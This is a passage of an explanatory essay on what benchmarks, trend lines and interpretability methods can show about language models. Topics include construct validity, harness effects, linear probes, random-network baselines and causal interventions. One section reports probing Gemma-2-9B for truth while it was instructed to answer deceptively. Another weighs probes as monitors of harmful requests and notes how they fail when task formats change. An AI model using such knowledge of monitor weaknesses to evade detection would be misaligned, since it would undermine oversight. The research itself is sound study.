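| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Takes at least some questions from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |

Of the definitions that designers did give, 47.8% were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Almost every paper had at least one weakness. The percentages are approximate because most papers had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

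Small details of a test can limit what its scores show. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on these questions poorly predicts its performance with larger numbers, which language models tend to handle badly. They also discuss GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems that its designers described as useful for probing informal reasoning. The problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic. Models also did much worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because some of the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but want more clarity from people who treat it as a test of logical reasoning.

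A valid test of reasoning in general is harder to define. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers three answers from psychology. According to Denny Borsboom, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for language models, since researchers have traced the internal causes of only fairly narrow behaviours, such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of the scores. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in working out what reasoning is.

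Freiesleben prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other abilities and to things people can observe. A researcher who wants to test reasoning would first set out such a network, perhaps borrowing one from the study of human intelligence. In his example, reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and it should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task and checks that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task. Finally, she combines the task scores into a reasoning score and checks, across many models, whether it correlates as expected with scores for the other abilities.

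If the correlations differ from those the network predicts, either the benchmarks or the network may be at fault, and the data do not show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers are only beginning to develop rigorous methods. He also accepts that a network based on human abilities may not suit language models. Some studies suggest that models can score very highly on reasoning and very poorly on working memory, which would be surprising in a person.

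A successful network would justify predicting results on one test from results on another, which a single score cannot do. That knowledge would still be only correlational, and Borsboom holds that no correlation, however large, is enough for validity. Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure should produce systematic correlations, so finding the expected ones is at least a necessary condition. This is reasonable, but the test is easier to pass than it looks because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Across a group of models, reasoning scores could rise with memory scores only because both rise with size.

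### Separating abilities from size

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 publicly available language models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, covering skills such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as they change places. The average rank correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size could predict, so size accounts for some of the correlation but far from all of it.

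The simplest forecast uses nothing but size. If model j has nⱼ weights, its expected score on question set i is

Bᵢⱼ = cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)/(1 + exp[−αᵢ(log nⱼ − βᵢ)]).

Here cᵢ is the score from guessing, βᵢ reflects how hard the questions are, and αᵢ controls how steeply scores rise with size. Small models score close to cᵢ and very large ones approach 100%. This formula explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the question set.

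Kearns then proposed a statistical model in which scores depend on five hidden abilities. Each ability depends partly on model size, and each question set has its own error term to account for quirks such as odd wording. An existing method, observational scaling laws, also condenses many scores into a few numbers but does not allow for such errors. To compare the two methods, Kearns left out one question set at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing set to learn how it related to those abilities, and forecast the highest 20%.

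Kearns's method had an average squared error of 1.16 on a transformed scale, against 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. It did better than size alone on all 19 question sets, which is good evidence that results on other tests help predict a model's score. The evidence that it is better than observational scaling laws is weak, because it did better on only 12 of the 19 sets, the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the gap between the averages came from a single set. The method withheld the scores it was predicting, but all the scores were public before the analysis began, so the forecasts were not fixed in advance.

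The study also addresses whether language models have a general ability comparable to general intelligence in people. Earlier researchers had found one dominant factor behind many benchmark scores, which one team named "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that this factor is mostly a proxy for model size. An ordinary analysis of the 19 question sets produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation, while Kearns's model divided most of the variation among three factors (41%, 36% and 14%). But a version that transformed the scores in the same way and ignored size found nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the information about size. Kearns does not claim that the hidden abilities cause the scores, since the data are purely observational.

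### Harnesses and faulty tests

The conditions of a test can change a score even when the model stays the same. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test by passing information to the model and carrying out the actions it chooses. Harnesses matter a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. AI systems receive no instructions and must explore each game, infer its rules and goals, and plan their actions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

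OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the test in September 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at about $19,000 rather than $26,000.

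TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also corrects a widely shared comparison, which TNW had repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

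Even so, TNW's headline goes too far. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the same harness, so the model made a large difference too. Which score to use depends on the forecast: the 99.9% is relevant to someone who plans to run Astra with the adapter, and the 62.7% to someone comparing models with the same support. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who considers that Astra effectively reached human parity on the benchmark because it beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96% of levels. Extending his claim from these games to learning in general would require the kind of evidence that Freiesleben asks for.

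Faulty grading can also change a score. SWE-bench Verified measures how well models fix problems in real software, using automated tests to check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about one in six of the benchmark's 500. The share across the whole benchmark is unknown because the auditors chose problems that models found hard.

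The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Flawed tests can lower the score of a model that programs well, and earlier exposure can raise the score of a weaker model that has memorized the expected answer. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may therefore have little to do with programming ability.

### Trend lines

Investigators also forecast models that do not exist yet, often by extending a trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of new models. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

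h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/T).

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the doubling time, T, was 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 89 days using data since 2024. METR's other estimates from the same update show that most of this difference comes from the choice of period.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
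| Kwa and colleagues, since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

These lines are predictive knowledge without a mechanism, since they relate horizons to dates but don't explain why horizons grow. They can still be tested as forecasts. In METR's January figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. A doubling time of 207 days implies about 150 minutes nine months later, but Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320 minutes. A March 2026 correction by METR lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is too little to account for the difference. One pair of models is weak evidence, but it fits the faster growth since 2024.

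A fitted curve cannot show when growth will slow down, and D'Amour and colleagues use a simulated epidemic to explain why. In a standard model, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. At first almost everyone can catch it, so S is close to N and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β or D separately.

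For example, a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. In both cases, infections double about every three and a half days. But in a population of one million, about 300,000 people are infected at the peak if infections last ten days, and only about 15,000 if they last one day. Epidemiologists distinguish such cases using outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

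Time horizons might follow a logistic curve, which starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, K. When the horizon reaches h, it is below the original exponential by a fraction h/K. At a fifth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 20%, no larger than METR's correction to some recent values. A ceiling five times as high as the current horizon could therefore be very hard to detect, even though a trend line that doubles every 89 days would pass it in about seven months. Horizons may also exceed the range that can be measured before their growth ends. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

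Trends can also accelerate. Kearns plots the computing power used to train language models, with data from the research group Epoch AI. This computing power took about five years to grow tenfold before 2017, and about 1.2 years since then. The change followed the invention of the Transformer, a network design that lets developers train very large models efficiently. Nobody could have foreseen it from the earlier figures alone.

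## Correlational knowledge of what goes on inside a model

People can forecast a model's outputs without mentioning anything inside it. A correlational claim about the interior names a property and a place where the activations vary with it. If z is the property and h the list of activations at some layer, the claim is that, over a stated set of inputs,

p(z | h) ≠ p(z),

so somebody who knows h can predict z better than somebody who doesn't. In the bracket classifier, z might be whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones as the string is read. If this happens in half of the strings, p(z) is 0.5. A researcher who looks at the activations and can then give a probability of 0.98 for some strings and 0.02 for others has found an association.

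Correlational knowledge, unlike a forecast of outputs, gives the researcher a named variable to look for in other layers and networks. But the inequality doesn't involve the network's output, so it doesn't show whether any later layer uses z.

Being able to extract z from the activations also leaves open whether the network did any computation to obtain it. The activations of a deterministic network depend entirely on its input, so, as *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, they cannot contain information that the input lacks. For example, the string alone determines whether closing brackets ever outnumber opening ones, reading from left to right. The interesting findings are about how the information is represented, such as whether a simple method can extract z at one layer but not at an earlier one.

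### Linear probes

To build a linear probe, the researcher labels each of her strings 1 if closing brackets ever get ahead and 0 if they don't. She runs the strings through the network, records the activations at one layer, and fits the formula

p̂(z = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Fitting changes only w and b, not the network. The researcher then tests the probe on strings she did not use for fitting. She compares its accuracy, the share of these strings it labels correctly, with the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. If 90% of the strings have the property, a probe with 90% accuracy does no better than guessing that every string has it.

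A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups of strings. A low score doesn't rule out that the network uses the distinction between them, because a network can use information that a linear probe misses. Suppose that two activations are each 0 or 1, and z is 1 when they differ. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right, but a later layer of the network could easily compute z from the two activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real case, in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) says that decodability is necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. It is necessary if any kind of decoder counts, but not if the decoder must be linear.

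### Attribution maps

A feature-attribution map gives each part of one input a score for its importance to one output. The simplest kind uses the input gradient. A researcher takes a photograph that a classifier labels "dog", calculates

Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

for every pixel xᵢ, where f is the classifier's score for "dog", and displays the results as a picture with the high-scoring pixels bright.

Each Sᵢ describes only the effect of a tiny change to one pixel of one photograph, but people often take the map to show which parts of the photograph the classifier relied on. An input can have a small gradient even when the model relies on it. This can happen even in a network with one input x and the output σ(x). At x = 8 the gradient is only 0.0003, yet setting x to 0 would cut the output from 0.9997 to 0.5.

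*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in this field, describes other problems with attribution maps. Some maps still look plausible after researchers replace the classifier's weights with random numbers. Researchers have also altered images so that the map changed drastically while the classifier's prediction stayed the same. How a map looks is therefore poor evidence about the classifier. The paper suggests scoring a map instead by how well its values correlate with the effects of altering those parts of the input.

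### Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions

A researcher with a probe must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidates instead. It is a second network, trained on the activations from one layer of the first. It converts h into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds h from them:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ,

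where fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder learned for that feature. Researchers hope that each feature will match one recognisable concept. One common score measures how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals, which has no direct bearing on whether the features match concepts.

An autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine by hand, so researchers automate the work. They collect passages in which a feature is active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then test the description, for example by fuzzing, in which a language model is given passages with certain words marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the judge ranks a randomly chosen correctly marked passage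 above a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

This score measures how well a short description predicts where a feature is active. A feature that is active only on the word "the" could get a perfect score even if the network never uses it.

### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to vary with the photographs, because the neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

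*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through this network and averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions in which its activations varied most, and tested whether each component correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several components passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, although none of the network's weights came from training.

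A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is really no association, so about 5% of tests on unrelated quantities will pass a threshold of 0.05. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers. She should expect about 30 false findings from these 600 tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 passes the uncorrected threshold, while passing the corrected one takes about 0.23. Testing on new data also helps, because only one or two of the 30 false findings would be likely to pass the uncorrected threshold again on new sentences.

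The researchers left out the correction on purpose and did not expect their correlations to survive it. They call this the easy case. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because it may reflect a real association. A random network still turns the same words into the same numbers, so a probe can learn from the labelled reviews which numbers go with words like "awful". The probe can then predict the sentiment of new reviews even though the network itself has not computed it.

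### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can do most of the computation itself. In the extreme case, a researcher could train a large probe on the raw input until it solved the whole task, and its accuracy would show nothing about the network.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. Suppose a probe labels words by part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 2. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, and a probe can learn them only by memorising words. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) gives their measure, selectivity, as

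selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In an invented example, a large probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity (the gap between the two scores) is 25 points rather than 5, so it is better evidence that the activations themselves separate parts of speech. Other researchers measure how much training data a probe needs to reach good accuracy, since a property in a convenient format should be easier to learn.

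A selective probe may still pick up only what the words of the text already convey. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes of language models with several controls, including probes trained on shuffled labels, on a random compression of the activations into 64 numbers, and on the words of the text alone. The original probes consistently beat those trained on shuffled labels, but they did not beat the words-only probes in every model and layer. Where they did not, there is little reason to think the model does more than carry the words forward in its activations.

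### Trained networks against random ones

A randomised network makes a stricter baseline than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, fits a probe to each, and counts how many of them score at least as well as the probe on the trained network. If that number is m, then

p = (1 + m)/(B + 1).

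With 100 copies the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. For film-review sentiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The gap between the trained network and the random copies widened in later layers, so training may have added something. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

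The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Some researchers had taken success at this task as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. For this task, the random copies kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, compared with about 38% after the names had passed through random layers. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The model does learn something about geography in its layers, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

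A layer may contain the property even if it does no better than its random counterpart, because the comparison measures only what training added. If the random copy keeps the trained embeddings, the comparison isolates the contribution of the later layers. Randomizing the embeddings too extends the comparison to what they learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, with several random versions of each. One version had the model's weights from before training. In two others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, keeping the trained embeddings in one and randomising them in the other. As a control, they also fed a trained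 model new random numbers in place of each word, even when a word was repeated.

They trained autoencoders on these models, each with 64 times as many features as the layer had activations and only 32 features active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and a large language model wrote and tested descriptions of them. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The scores were closest in the larger models. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower, which is consistent with an earlier study of one-layer networks that found different scores for trained and random networks.

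Features from random models tended to be active on only one or a few distinct words. In trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The average description score did not reflect this difference, because simple features are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough by itself to show that sparse autoencoders have found something real in a trained model, and they recommend random baselines as a routine check.

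### Decodable information that the model may not use

Even if a property passes all these checks, which would mean that training made it easy to decode, the network may not use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a toy model that gives each of two answers a score and picks the higher. For example, suppose answer A always scores 2, while answer B scores 1 when B is correct and 0 when A is correct. The model always picks A, but a probe that reads B's score gets every question right, including those the model gets wrong. The model's choice doesn't depend on the information the probe reads, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model knew the answer and hid it.

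To find out whether a real model uses a property, researchers must alter the model's activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.98.

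Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to see which parts of the activations mattered. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's weights, |w·dᵢ|, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in each feature. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those to which the model's preference was most sensitive.

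Next they removed sets of 16 features from the activations and measured how often the answer changed and how far the probe's reading shifted.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and by how active they are | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
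| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe shifted its reading three times as much as those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that alignment is a poor way to choose features because it doesn't show whether a feature is ever active. They chose their most effective set partly by activity, and it shifted the probe's reading more than any other set. A large effect on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant to the answer.

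The paper's title makes the result sound more negative than it is. Removing the whole direction that the probe reads changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something in that direction. The gap between the sets is also smaller in a stricter check, which ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that check, removing features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, and removing an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe changed 8.5%.

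In a run of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. This suggests that the features did not simply control whether the model answered honestly. All of these results come from one layer of one model on one task.

A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to what a model relies on, because they are partly arbitrary. Tiwari and colleagues refitted a different probe with increasingly strong penalties on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but of the 30 features that mattered most in the unpenalised version, only 23, then 18, then 4 remained in the top 30. The choice of penalty would therefore have greatly changed which features the model appeared to rely on.

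Other studies from late 2026 had similar results. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks trained on puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Probes could decode many facts about a puzzle, but removing the directions they used had about as much effect as removing random ones. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. A probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, so its accuracy could not show that altering the activations had the greatest effect at layer 5.

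A decodable property can have the opposite effect from the one researchers suspect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a stage of training at which a small language model did worse than chance on a task with repeated names. A direction in the model's activations showed whether a name had appeared before, so it was a plausible cause of the errors. Removing this direction lowered accuracy further, from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%.

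Researchers also need to be careful about concluding that a model does not use some piece of information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tried to remove information about which language a model was working in. In some settings, the accuracy of a probe fitted before the removal fell nearly to chance, as if the information had gone, but a probe fitted afterwards still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time. Unchanged behaviour would therefore not have shown that the model ignored the language. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) handled a similar problem well. When one of its attempts to steer a model failed a check set in advance, it drew no conclusion from that attempt in either direction.

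### Uses of a correlation

Tiwari and colleagues' results also give a good reason to use probes. Testing each of the 16,384 features separately on all 1,600 of their statements would take about 26 million runs of the model, so they needed a way to choose candidates with less computation, and the probe supplied one. The features most aligned with the probe changed more than seven times as many answers as random features, and those chosen for activity as well as alignment changed more than twenty times as many. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for all its criticism, exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses.

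A correlation is enough for some purposes. Koplik spots do not cause measles, but a doctor who sees them can isolate a child before the rash appears. *Reading the Room* (2026) found a similar sign in a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change. One direction in the network's activations indicated when its predictions were unreliable but did not cause the unreliability. An engineer could use such a signal as a warning. Internal signs may also help to forecast how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tried to do this with the attention patterns of their bracket classifiers.

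A probe that detects harmful requests to a chatbot could be well worth running whether or not the chatbot uses the information that the probe reads. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and that the probe flags 90 of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. Only about one in twelve of the flagged requests would be harmful, but staff would find 90 of the 100 harmful requests by reading 1,089 requests instead of 100,000.

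Such a monitor has to meet the standards for a forecast, including tests on the kinds of input it will receive in practice. Tiwari and colleagues cite work in which highly accurate probes had picked up the format of a task rather than the kind of reasoning they were meant to detect. A probe like that could fail as soon as the format changed. An engineer would need more evidence to try to stop the harmful answers by deleting what the probe reads, because the deletion might leave the answers unchanged or, as with the repeated names, make things worse.

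## Causal knowledge from interventions

A probe can read information from a model's activations that the model does not use, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose that a fair coin, Z, determines both an activation h and an output y. Heads makes both of them 1, and tails makes both of them 0. Anyone who sees that h is 1 knows that the coin landed heads, so y must be 1 as well:

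p(y = 1 | h = 1) = 1.

Now suppose that a researcher sets h to 1 by hand, however the coin lands. The coin still determines y, so y is 1 only half the time:

p(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) = 0.5.

In Judea Pearl's notation, "do(h = 1)" means replacing whatever normally determines h with the value 1 and leaving the rest of the system alone. The coin is a confounder, a common cause of h and y, just as air pressure affects both a barometer and the rain. In a language model, Z might be whether the subject of a sentence is plural, h an activation that is high for plural subjects, and y the choice of "are" over "is". The activation could predict the verb perfectly even if the model chose the verb using another copy of the same information.

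Observation alone cannot reveal this. In a second system, the coin determines h, and h determines y. Records of the two systems look identical because h and y always match in both. But h has no control over y in the first system and complete control in the second, where p(y = 1 | do(h = 1)) is 1.

Confounding can make a harmful treatment look helpful. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) invent a population in which a quarter of people have a natural resistance to a disease. With a drug, resistant patients always survive and the others always die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors give the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant people have. As a result, 74% of those who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't.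 But 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did.

### Pearl's hierarchy

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Questions about association concern what to expect after seeing something, questions about intervention concern what would happen if somebody did something, and counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. One counterfactual question is what share of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. In Bareinboim and colleagues' population, the answer is only about 2%, because almost none of those patients were resistant. The doctors were giving the drug to the right people, although giving it to everyone would have been very harmful.

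| Level | Example from a language model | Kind of knowledge that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does this activation vary with the choice of "are" over "is"? | Predictive or correlational |
| Intervention | How often would the model choose "are" if somebody set the activation high? | Interventional |
| Counterfactual | The model chose "is" for this sentence. Would it have chosen "are" if the activation had been high? | Mechanistic, or a rerun of the same input with the change |

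Predictive and correlational knowledge both belong on the first level. A researcher needs only records of the model running normally to forecast its outputs or to identify a feature that varies with them. If she forecasts what the model will do after she alters it, she is answering a second-level question. Mechanistic knowledge spans all three levels, because with a complete account of the parts and their connections she could answer questions on each of them.

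In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop cannot tell from its past sales alone how customers would react to a new price. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this rule. They showed that if a causal system is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible systems, there is zero probability that its lower-level facts settle every higher-level question.

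*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that observations alone never determine the effects of interventions, because for every system there is another that fits the same observations but responds differently to interventions. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that in a family of simple systems with n yes-or-no variables, the number of further bits needed to specify the effects of interventions can grow in proportion to n², even with unlimited observations. Doubling the number of variables then roughly quadruples the number of bits.

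These theorems concern what data can show without further assumptions. Researchers often infer causes from observations by adding assumptions, for example about which variables can affect which. Their conclusions then depend partly on those assumptions, which experiments cannot always check. Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions can be verified statistically, even with ideal experiments.

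Experiments can leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients who take a drug survive, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save a quarter of the patients and kill another quarter. The trial cannot distinguish these possibilities, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

Networks are easier to study in this respect, because a researcher can run a network that uses no randomness twice on the same sentence, with and without an alteration. If removing a component leaves accuracy at 50%, she can check whether every answer stayed the same or whether as many answers became correct as became incorrect. This agrees with another of Ibeling and Icard's results, that in a fully deterministic system the facts about interventions determine all the counterfactuals.

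Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Their caution is more justified for claims about concepts than for claims about activations. A researcher can find out what a model would have written if activation 312 had been 5 by setting it to 5 and rerunning the model. To find out what the model would have written if it had "taken the subject to be plural", she first has to show which activations represent that. Her rerun also covers only the sentences she has tried.

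### Ablation

In an ablation, a researcher removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. Suppose she wants to know how a language model chooses the verb after "The keys near the door". The model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. She can measure the behaviour by subtracting the logit for "is" from that for "are". She records this difference for many sentences, runs them again while overwriting one component's activations, and compares the results. She then repeats the test on other components of similar size, because overwriting almost any component may do some harm.

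A researcher studying how a model handles grammar has to decide what to replace the original activations with. If an activation normally lies between 9 and 11, later layers have never received a zero there, and a zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to grammar. Replacing the activation with its average, 10, removes only the information that varies between sentences.

A single neuron is often a poor component to intervene on. Millière and Buckner explain in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one neuron often helps encode several properties, and that information about one property is usually spread over many neurons. Ablating a neuron may therefore disturb several properties without fully removing any of them.

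They describe a method called iterative nullspace projection, which aims to remove a property instead of a neuron. To remove grammatical number, the researcher trains a linear probe to distinguish singular from plural words. If w is the list of the probe's weights, she replaces each list of activations h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w/|w|²,

which deletes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the rest. A new probe may still detect grammatical number from another direction, so she trains one, deletes its direction too, and continues until linear probes fail. If the model then makes more mistakes with verbs, it was probably using some of what she deleted.

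Researchers have also used this method to change a property instead of deleting it. In "The pilot that the guards admire is tall", the main verb should agree with "pilot", not with "guards" in the relative clause. One experiment altered BERT's activations to encode the main verb's position as inside the clause, and then as outside it. If BERT uses clause boundaries correctly, the first change should produce more errors and the second fewer. This pattern is stronger evidence than a general fall in accuracy, because simply damaging the activations would not explain the improvement.

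### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. The researcher first runs the model on a "clean" sentence, such as "The keys near the door", and saves its activations. She then runs it on a "corrupted" sentence that differs in one relevant respect, such as "The key near the door". She then runs the model on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrites one component's activations with those saved from the clean run.

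Suppose that the score for "are" minus the score for "is" comes to 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The usual measure of success is

recovery = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 75%.

The patch has undone three-quarters of the effect of changing the sentence, but that is not necessarily the component's share of the computation. If the information passes through an early component and then a later one, patching either may undo 75% of the effect, so percentages for different components can add up to far more than 100%.

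The percentage recovered also depends on the scale. Of the probability the model gives the two verbs, "are" gets 98.2% in the clean run, 11.9% in the corrupted run and 92.4% in the patched run. Measured in probabilities, the same patch therefore recovers 93% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. The original patch tests whether a component's clean activations are enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse patch tests whether the behaviour depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend doing both, and Joshi and colleagues support this recommendation.

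### Steering

A researcher steers a model by pushing its activations in a chosen direction:

h′ = h + αv.

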